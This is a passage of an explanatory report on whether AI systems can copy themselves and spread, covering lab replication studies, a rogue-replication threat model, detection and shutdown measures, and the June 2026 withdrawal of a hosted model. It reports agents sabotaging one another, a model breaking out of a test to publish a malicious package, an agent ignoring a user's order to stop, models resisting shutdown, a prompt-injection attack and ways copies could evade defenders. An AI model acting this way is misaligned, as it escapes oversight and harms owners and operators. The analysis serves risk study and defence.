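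The researchers had given all these models a specific reason to act. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. So the evidence that models can copy themselves is much stronger than the evidence that they are inclined to. Someone who wants to release an AI worm doesn't need a model with that inclination, because a prompt supplies the goal. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each copy passed the prompt on to the next.

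### The studies side by side

The success rates for Air and colleagues leave out refusals.

| Study | Model doing the work, and what it copied | What researchers told it | What made the task easier | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each copying itself | Copy yourself | Access already granted | A separate copy running | 50% and 90% |
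| Fudan University, 2025 | 32 models, each copying itself | Copy yourself | Access already granted | A separate copy running | 11 models could do it |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; no complete copy | Complete separate tasks | Ten attempts per task | One success in ten | Above 50% on 15 of 20 kinds of task |
| Air and colleagues, hosted models | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, copying Qwen3.5-122B | Break in and install a working copy | A named target with one planted flaw and no monitoring | The copy answers requests | 81% and 33% |
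| Air and colleagues, open-weight model | Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | Break in and install a working copy | The same, plus a second agent for the installation | The copy answers requests | 33% |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model from 2025; agent software on each machine, the model only where there was a GPU | Take over as many machines as possible | Planted flaws on every machine, no active defenses, outside GPUs at the start | An independent agent started on the machine | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
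| Zhou and Freeman, hardware test | Qwen3.5-9B, installing Llama 3.1-8B | Get the model running | No break-in | The model runs | 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Zhou and Freeman, emulated devices | GLM-5.2 on a separate server, installing Llama 3.1-8B | Spread to the other devices | An entry point with no login | A working model and a new agent on the device | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

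## Whether a self-copying AI could survive outside the laboratory

The researchers who got models to copy themselves supplied the target machines, and nobody tried to remove the copies. Outside a laboratory, a self-copying AI would also need money to keep renting computers or a way to keep stealing them, and it would have to hide from searches and recover after people shut copies down.

### METR's threat model

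METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked on this question since 2023. It first proposed testing whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a paper by the Fudan University group, points out that the proposed tests did not require an agent to obtain a model's weights. An agent could instead make copies that used a company's hosted model over the internet.

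In November 2024 METR described how such agents could become dangerous, calling the scenario the rogue replication threat model. It begins when a capable model's weights get out, because the developer releases them, somebody steals them or an agent copies them. Some agents then work for no person or organization, because somebody set them loose or they stopped following instructions. They earn money, spend it on computing power and run more copies, until they can do the work of thousands of people or more. To avoid being shut down, they spread across many hidden groups of computers.

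METR found no decisive barrier to any of this. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use shell companies to get around sellers' identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards instead. METR also judged that agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities if they used known anonymity methods competently.

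The income estimate looks somewhat high. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from business email fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, and 5 percent of that is $145 million, though victims don't report every fraud. According to Air and colleagues, it costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent an Nvidia A100, a GPU that can run the 27-billion-weight Qwen model from their tests. With $145 million, agents could rent about 8,000 to 17,000 of these GPUs for a year if they had no other expenses.

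The ability to do all this seemed further off when METR wrote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the threshold at tasks that would take a person weeks, when GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would reach about 36 hours by the end of 2026 and two working weeks by the spring of 2027. An agent that only has to spread may be capable of it even sooner. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* kept going for a week on a small model with the right software around it.

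METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later also examined hiding, but inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the study covered agents they used internally. METR (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. A company can inspect all its own machines, so agents elsewhere would be harder to find. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

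While models were getting better at copying themselves, AI companies gave the ability less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason to require stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it can't delay a release.

### Seven weeks to 75,000 copies

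Zhou and Freeman expected a self-spreading model to take days to double its numbers, whereas Slammer took seconds. If the model doubled every three days, one copy would take just over 16 doublings, or about seven weeks, to become 75,000, which is about as many computers as Slammer infected.

Removing copies slows this down. With a three-day doubling time, the number of copies grows by 26 percent a day. If defenders remove a share s of them at the end of each day, then after t days one copy has become

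(2^(1/3) × (1 − s))^t

| Share removed each day | Time for one copy to become 75,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 13 weeks |
| 15% | 23 weeks |
| 20% | Nearly 4 years |
| 25% | Never, because the number halves every 12 days |

The threshold is just under 21 percent a day. At that rate, defenders remove half the existing copies every three days, the time the copies take to double. Small differences matter a great deal near the threshold. Defenders who raise their daily share from 15 to 20 percent gain more than three years. The formula gives averages, however, and an outbreak that has only one copy ends if defenders remove it.

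Ordinary security work is too slow to remove 21 percent of the copies a day. Air and colleagues cite an industry report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half the copies every ten days, or about 7 percent a day, the AI would reach 75,000 copies in ten weeks. Conficker's victims removed about 0.1 percent of infections a day. But a copy of a capable model should be easier to notice than Conficker was on a forgotten office computer, because someone pays for the expensive GPU time it uses. Seven weeks is also long enough to organize an emergency response, which nobody could do against Slammer.

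### Renting or stealing the hardware

A population of AI copies that doubles every three days needs twice as many computers every three days. If each copy runs on one rented A100, 75,000 copies cost between $660 million and $1.3 billion a year. That is between a quarter and a half of the 2023 losses from business email fraud, so agents that had to pay for their own computers would probably run short of money before reaching that number.

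In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) thought legal work such as freelance programming could pay for running and copying a model, though not for training a better one. A single reward for reporting a software flaw might cover several months of computing. Crime earns more, with an average ransom of about $5 million in 2024, but it attracts the police and security researchers. A model could also break into other people's computers. But Rohlf considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could find and exploit flaws in real time, and partly because agents can't usually study a remote system closely enough to find a way in.

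The first of those reasons is out of date, and the second is weaker than it was. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* worked out for itself how to break into most machines on a network, although all of them had planted flaws. Because it ran on stolen GPUs, each new infection cost the attacker nothing. It also didn't rely on a model hosted by a company, so no company could refuse its requests or close its account.

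Agents that steal computers need less money, but they still have to find suitable machines. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running one takes only a few, so a stolen copy doesn't need a whole data center. But Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

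Smaller models can run on more computers. Air and colleagues note that models with fewer than 40 billion weights can run on a top gaming card, which some home computers have. But most home computers are behind routers that block incoming connections, and small models are worse at breaking in. Qwen3.6-27B took full control of its target in 58 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and that target had an easily exploited flaw and no defenses. So the hardware objection still holds for the most capable models, while the objection for small models is that they lack skill. That second objection will probably weaken, because small models are improving quickly.

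### Staying unnoticed

Sceptics also argue that a model's weights are too large to move unnoticed. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, but only 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centers.

Air and colleagues agree that a self-copying agent leaves signs, such as large transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model servers and network scans. But they argue that defenders might still miss it, partly because large transfers are routine where people work with AI. The agents in their tests also moved the weights by different methods and set up each copy differently, so no single pattern would catch them all. And each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, which is faster than most security teams respond.

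The point about routine transfers is the strongest, because a copy needs a machine with a GPU, and many of those machines belong to companies that work with AI. An accounting firm would have more reason to question a very large download, but it probably has no computer that could run the model. Varying the setup helps less, since the owner of a GPU can see that the GPU is busy without recognizing the software. The 30 to 60 minutes don't include the search for targets, which would add time and create more activity that could be detected.

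Hiding also slows growth. An agent that uses only a tenth of a stolen GPU's capacity is less likely to attract attention, but it takes ten times as long to plan its next attack. This gives defenders more time to find it by other means.

### Recovering after losses

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that a population of copies would improve under pressure, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug, because copies that hide better or earn more money would last longer and leave more successors. This requires copies to differ from one another and pass on their differences. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they can differ only in their instructions, notes and software. In Zhou and Freeman's hardware test, notes helped new agents.

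Identical weights could also make many copies fail at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents built on the same model that kept making the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If thousands of copies all hid on the same cloud provider, that company could remove them together. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

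If defenders delete a copy but leave open the hole it came through, the next copy has less work to do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had left unfinished. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. The self-copying experiments had no such defenders, so there is little evidence on how well a population of copies would recover from a determined attempt to remove it.

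### Worms that people build with AI

Some sceptics think that worrying about self-copying AI distracts from people who already use AI to attack computers, and they have good evidence. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a Russian-speaking, apparently low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries within five weeks. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

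Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, studied how much AI could add to the damage from worms that people build and release. They considered only worms that can't rewrite themselves after release, so their estimates exclude worms that plan their own attacks. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is getting an elite exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a computer, and they call it elite if it works without the victim doing anything, lets an attacker run any program with an administrator's rights, and works on more than 10 million systems.

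WannaCry and NotPetya suggest that they are right. Both worms used a leaked American exploit and appeared within two months of the leak, so the rest of the work can't have taken long. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to millions of computers. Security then improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Rohlf adds that software flaws became too valuable to spies and criminals to waste on a worm that would be easily noticed.

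Together with the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The survey described an AI model that anyone could download without safeguards, and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The GovAI researchers' own risk model, which counts only the first major worm, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

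These numbers are rough. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminal groups are. They had also read an early version of the study, so the broad agreement between their totals and the researchers' is weaker confirmation than it looks. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

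The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both dates now look late. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was then dramatically better at this. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it. The date depends largely on when open-weight models catch up, and Air and colleagues judge these models not far behind.

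An elite exploit would also help an AI that spreads by itself. The hardest step for such an AI is finding machines it can enter, and a working exploit against 10 million systems would make that much easier. Patching flaws quickly therefore reduces the danger from both elite exploits and self-spreading AI.

### What models did without orders to spread

Whether a model would try to survive on its own is a separate question from whether it could. Air and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that it might try. Companies train agents to pursue long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish one if it keeps running and controls more resources. In 2026, several models did things that looked like parts of this behavior while completing ordinary assignments.

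In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of what agents do when their instructions conflict. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon took the others' changes for deliberate interference. Over four hours they disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the agents' malware as self-replicating.

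Nobody had told the agents to sabotage anything, so the test shows that a model may write self-copying code as a means to an unrelated goal. But the malware was separate from the models that wrote it, and the researchers had set up the conflict on purpose, so this isn't evidence that a model will copy itself to other machines. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

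Models have also entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that required retrieving a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

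Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident, according to Anthropic's later assessment. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to buy a number by using login details for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

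The failed payment is as informative about survival as the break-in, because METR's scenario needs agents that can earn and spend money. Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number, although it found a way to do without one. It also reached 15 outside systems but did not copy itself to any of them. Anthropic found that in each of the four incidents, the agents worked alone, did not try to conceal what they were doing, and had no goal beyond the exercise.

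The assessment does find that Mythos 5 was reckless. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model that ignores such evidence could do a lot of damage outside a test, even if escape is not its goal.

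Such activity can also go unnoticed for months. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A first search, through about 141,000 records of test runs, had missed it, even though the model had not hidden its actions and Anthropic had a full record of them. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Investigators looking for an AI on strangers' computers would not have such records to search.

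The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes what appears to be the same case as a swarm of agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anthropic found neither coordination nor secrecy in its own four incidents. Both would help an AI survive, but after breaking out of a test it would still have to find somewhere else to run.

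### Agents that run on hosted models

An agent may not need to move a model at all. OpenClaw, free software released in November 2025, runs an agent on the user's own computer but usually relies on a model hosted elsewhere. The agent can read email, run programs and act without waiting for a request. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw OpenClaw deleting the messages in her inbox. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

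Unlike Yue, some people don't know that they have an agent running. In early 2026, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report about Cline, an AI coding assistant. Another AI system read the title and followed the instruction, and after several more steps an official update to Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A person planned that attack, but it shows that agent software can spread through ordinary updates.

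Such an agent consists mostly of instructions, notes and login details, which can fit in a file far smaller than any capable model. Almost any computer can run its software, so the objections about conspicuous transfers and scarce GPUs don't apply. Some AI safety writers argue that the agent could also survive a ban by switching to another provider's model if one closed its account, and to an open-weight model if every provider refused.

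A self-copying AI would still need accounts that somebody pays for, though stolen ones could work for a while. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had criticized the Palisade tests, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet that let outsiders read the owners' login details, including their keys to hosted models. An agent with stolen keys could run at the owners' expense until they noticed the charges or canceled the keys.

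Few companies offer models that can manage long and difficult tasks, so those companies could do a lot to stop such agents if they recognized the activity. An agent could keep running on a weaker open-weight model, but it might no longer be able to find new accounts or computers. Switching providers also means switching models, and the new model may refuse to continue. In the Palisade tests, some models never refused the task, while others refused most of the time.

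## Switching off hosted AI models and recalling downloaded ones

Most AI in use today runs where people chose to run it. The provider of a hosted model can stop answering requests, but the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies that people have downloaded. In June 2026 the US government tested how quickly a company could withdraw a hosted model worldwide.

### Five hours in June

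On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations that defend computer systems could use it. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it on June 11.

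The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), apparently went up at 8:50 p.m., and both models were offline by 10.

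Other companies also offered Fable 5 to their customers, but Anthropic could reach all of them. Amazon removed both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. This handful of companies, all with contracts to protect, cut off access in an evening, while the defenders against Conficker had needed weeks to get more than a hundred domain registries to cooperate.

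When Fable 5 was switched off, running sessions began to fail and new requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which presumably counts everyone who could have selected it.

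The disruption was probably mild compared with what a later shutdown could cause. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and business customers of Copilot couldn't use it until an administrator turned it on, so few organizations can have come to rely on it. All of Anthropic's other models kept working. No customer's machine needed repair, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed.

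On June 26, the government let a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reports. It lifted the controls on June 30, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The withdrawal had lasted more than 18 days.

### What the withdrawal achieved

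The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

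Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was not alone in reaching it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the order removed a product from the market without removing the ability that had worried officials. To remove that ability, the government would have had to stop every comparable model, including Kimi, which belongs to a family of models that people can download.

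The withdrawal still gave Anthropic time to develop a fix. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Every user got the new classifier at once because Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic and its partners control. With a downloaded model, each owner decides whether to install a fix.

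It remains unclear whether the government had the legal power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers its legal basis plausible. Such controls best fit the weights, but someone who uses a hosted model never receives them, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on an American server. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was insufficient. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog raises similar doubts, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and the government then lifted the order, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

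The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that export controls only work where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers. That is a good objection to controlling files that people can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because all its users depend on the same few companies' servers. The order was crude because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, but it stopped the use of both models.

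Anthropic kept the weights, which is why it could restore service so quickly. In 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Switching off a hosted model therefore leaves a copy that the company can restart and a thief could steal.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA language models in 2023. On February 24 it offered the four models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four on the forum 4chan a week later. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight they took up about 236 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download that in a little over five hours.

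The link spread quickly, and CyberScoop found several torrents offering the model. Someone asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a link to one. On March 10, within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running the models on ordinary computers instead of in a data center. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrank the smallest model to about 3.5 gigabytes, so people could run it on a laptop without Meta's permission.

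Meta filed takedown requests, including one dated March 20 against a GitHub repository, a shared folder of code (Meta, 2023). The repository's owner, who used the name shawwn, had answered questions from The Verge about the leak on March 6. GitHub disabled the repository and the copies other users had made of it, 403 in all. The repository held only a script for downloading the weights, so removing it made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrents or anyone who already had the files.

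To recall a leaked model, a company would have to find every copy, including those on offline disks. If 10,000 people had downloaded LLaMA and Meta had persuaded 99.9 percent of them to delete it, any of the remaining ten could have put it back online the same day. File-sharing networks similarly survived lawsuits because people keep the files they want. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which made recall irrelevant for its own models.

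Companies have also tried to take back models they released on purpose. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, users had copies and were reposting them. The license allowed this, so Microsoft was in a weaker position than Meta, which could at least accuse people of infringing its copyright.

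Old models fall out of use as better ones appear, and hardly anyone would choose the original LLaMA today. For most models, this matters more than recall. It is less reassuring for a model that can break into computers, because the model keeps that ability as long as some computers still have the flaws it can exploit.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

People who want open models have had a better argument since June 2026. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security head Alex Stamos, asking the government to reverse its order. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that only defenders follow such orders. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* adds that attackers can turn to open or foreign models when a hosted one becomes unavailable. The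 letter was about a hosted model, but a defender with a downloaded one could have kept working that weekend regardless of the order.

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers also doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. Researchers can inspect the weights of a downloaded model and retrain it, which they can't do with a hosted one. Much of what is known about AI self-replication comes from experiments with open-weight models, including the one in which a worm spread through a simulated company network.

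Attackers get the same benefits, and no company sees what they ask the model. Supporters of open release reply that one more model adds little risk if attackers can already download something equally good. This argument is persuasive for a model that only matches existing ones, but it doesn't apply to the first open model with a dangerous new ability. It also makes that first release more consequential, because developers can cite it to justify later ones.

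A developer who is unsure about releasing a model's weights can host the model first and release the weights later, once defenders have had time to use it. Because a release can't be undone, this favors delay whenever a model can do something new and harmful, but gives little reason to hold back other models.

### When people depend on a model

Companies routinely switch off hosted models, usually without trouble because they give notice. At the end of July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on September 1 and suggested a replacement for each, but it let individual customers who had paid for a year keep one of the six. Before closing GitHub Models, a separate service for trying out AI models, on July 30, GitHub (2026) scheduled short interruptions on July 16 and 23, so a customer whose software broke on July 16 had two weeks to find out why. Facebook's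 engineers had never run a similar rehearsal for losing their whole network.

Some users object to losing a model however much notice they get. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion or a collaborator whose manner they liked. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT permanently on February 13, 2026 (Kim, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5*). Users petitioned again, though OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is still several hundred thousand people out of hundreds of millions.

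OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o shows that a company may reverse a shutdown for commercial reasons even when a newer model is available. The same customers would have been just as upset if OpenAI had retired the model for safety reasons. But OpenAI could have ignored the first protest, so the episode is not evidence that users can keep a model running against a company's will.

Businesses have more practical reasons to resist. A company that builds its product on one provider's model writes its instructions for that model and tests the results. When Fable 5 became unavailable, such a company could switch to Opus 4.8 from the same provider. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the company would have needed an account with another provider and time to repeat its tests. If regulators ever found a fault that all the leading models shared, the company might have no model to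 switch to. Anthropic made a similar point when it argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would halt all new releases of leading models.

Whole countries are in a similar position. According to European Union figures cited by Nolan, the bloc relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures to build up Europe's chips, data centers and AI, at an estimated cost of €422 billion over ten years. Marc Warner of the British company Faculty made a more modest recommendation in Fortune (2026), that businesses reduce their critical dependencies while alternatives mature.

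Spreading work across several suppliers makes each one easier to switch off, because its customers can move to another. But a government that wanted to stop AI in general would then have to deal with more companies in more countries, and some customers would choose open weights because nobody can withdraw them. The June order made one shutdown easy, but it may have made future shutdowns harder by giving customers a reason to choose open weights.

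### Shutdown duties in law

California came close to requiring developers to be able to switch off their models. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it applied to large, expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown", describe when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

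Early drafts of the bill did not make clear whether a developer would have to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Nobody could do that, so critics said the bill would end open release. The final version limited a full shutdown to training, models and modified versions that the developer itself controlled. A developer could have met that duty in full while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. To address the risk from those copies, the bill relied on its requirement that developers take reasonable care beforehand to prevent a model, or modified versions of it, from causing catastrophic harm.

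SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a model of this size. This might have helped shut down some copies outside the developer's control, but running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model.

California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not include a shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The theft of model weights counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or injury, and copies could have spread widely by then.

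The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission, since August 2026, to require providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and to fine those that don't comply. A provider could obey such an order within hours if it hosted the model itself, as Anthropic did. If the model was open-weight, the provider could take down its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, but it couldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded. The Act also requires a stop button or something similar for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, though the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay those rules until as late as December 2027.

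The United States has no comparable statute, but a government order in June still led Anthropic to switch off a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, because officials can now force any model they consider too dangerous off the market. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law. A clear law would also help get models switched off quickly. Anthropic obeyed an order of doubtful legality within five hours, but another company might have gone to court first and left its model running.

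### Models that accept being switched off

Some companies also write rules for the models themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine people's ability to shut it down, though Claude may say it disagrees.

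Such rules address a problem that researchers have seen in tests. Some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, sometimes after being told to allow it, while many others complied. Clearer instructions usually reduced the interference but did not always end it. Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to avoid shutdown itself or just to finish their work.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 by no longer sending it requests. A company doesn't need a model's cooperation to do this, as long as it controls the servers and the model can't tamper with those controls. Cooperation matters more for an agent that has access to the machines it runs on, like the one that kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop. A rule that a company trains into an open-weight model lasts only until somebody retrains it.

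## Emergency measures against an AI that has already spread

Once copies of an AI are running on strangers' computers, its developer can't withdraw it, and anyone who wants to stop it has to act on the machines and networks the copies use. A company can take the mildest measures on its own network and undo them the same day. At the other extreme, a study from the research organization RAND considers whether the United States could stop an AI by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth.

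### Isolating machines and tracing stolen computers

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends several defenses against worms like the one its researchers built. One is to divide a network into segments so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. In the experiment, every machine could reach all the rest, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. If the 33 machines had been in three separate groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have reached only ten others. Another defense, known as zero trust, requires proof of identity for every request, even between machines in the same office. Both take work in advance because administrators have to find out which machines depend on one another, and a mistake can cut off a system the organization needs, such as payroll. The researchers didn't test either defense against their worm.

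A company can also disconnect infected machines during an outbreak if it notices in time. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because it sent its model hundreds of requests for each target. It infected roughly three machines a day, so a team that noticed it after two days would have had about six to disconnect. Slammer left defenders only minutes. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to speed up as models and hardware improve.

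Their worm was also easy to notice. Its copies reported back over unusual network ports, added their own login keys to the machines they entered, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. The researchers warn that a worm designed to hide could use its administrator rights to erase the logs that record such activity.

The worm also made no effort to hide its use of stolen GPUs. The machines with those GPUs are the ones to find first, because the copies on small devices can't plan without them. Cloud companies already look for hijacked machines that mine cryptocurrency, and they could also look for ones that run a language model. This is harder, because few customers have a reason to mine, while many rent GPUs to run models. A company would have to compare each customer's activity with that customer's usual work, which means monitoring customers more closely. Some policy researchers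 also want governments to track advanced chips and require built-in location features, mainly to catch smugglers. Those measures would help investigators find a chip but not learn what it was running.

### The race to patch PHP

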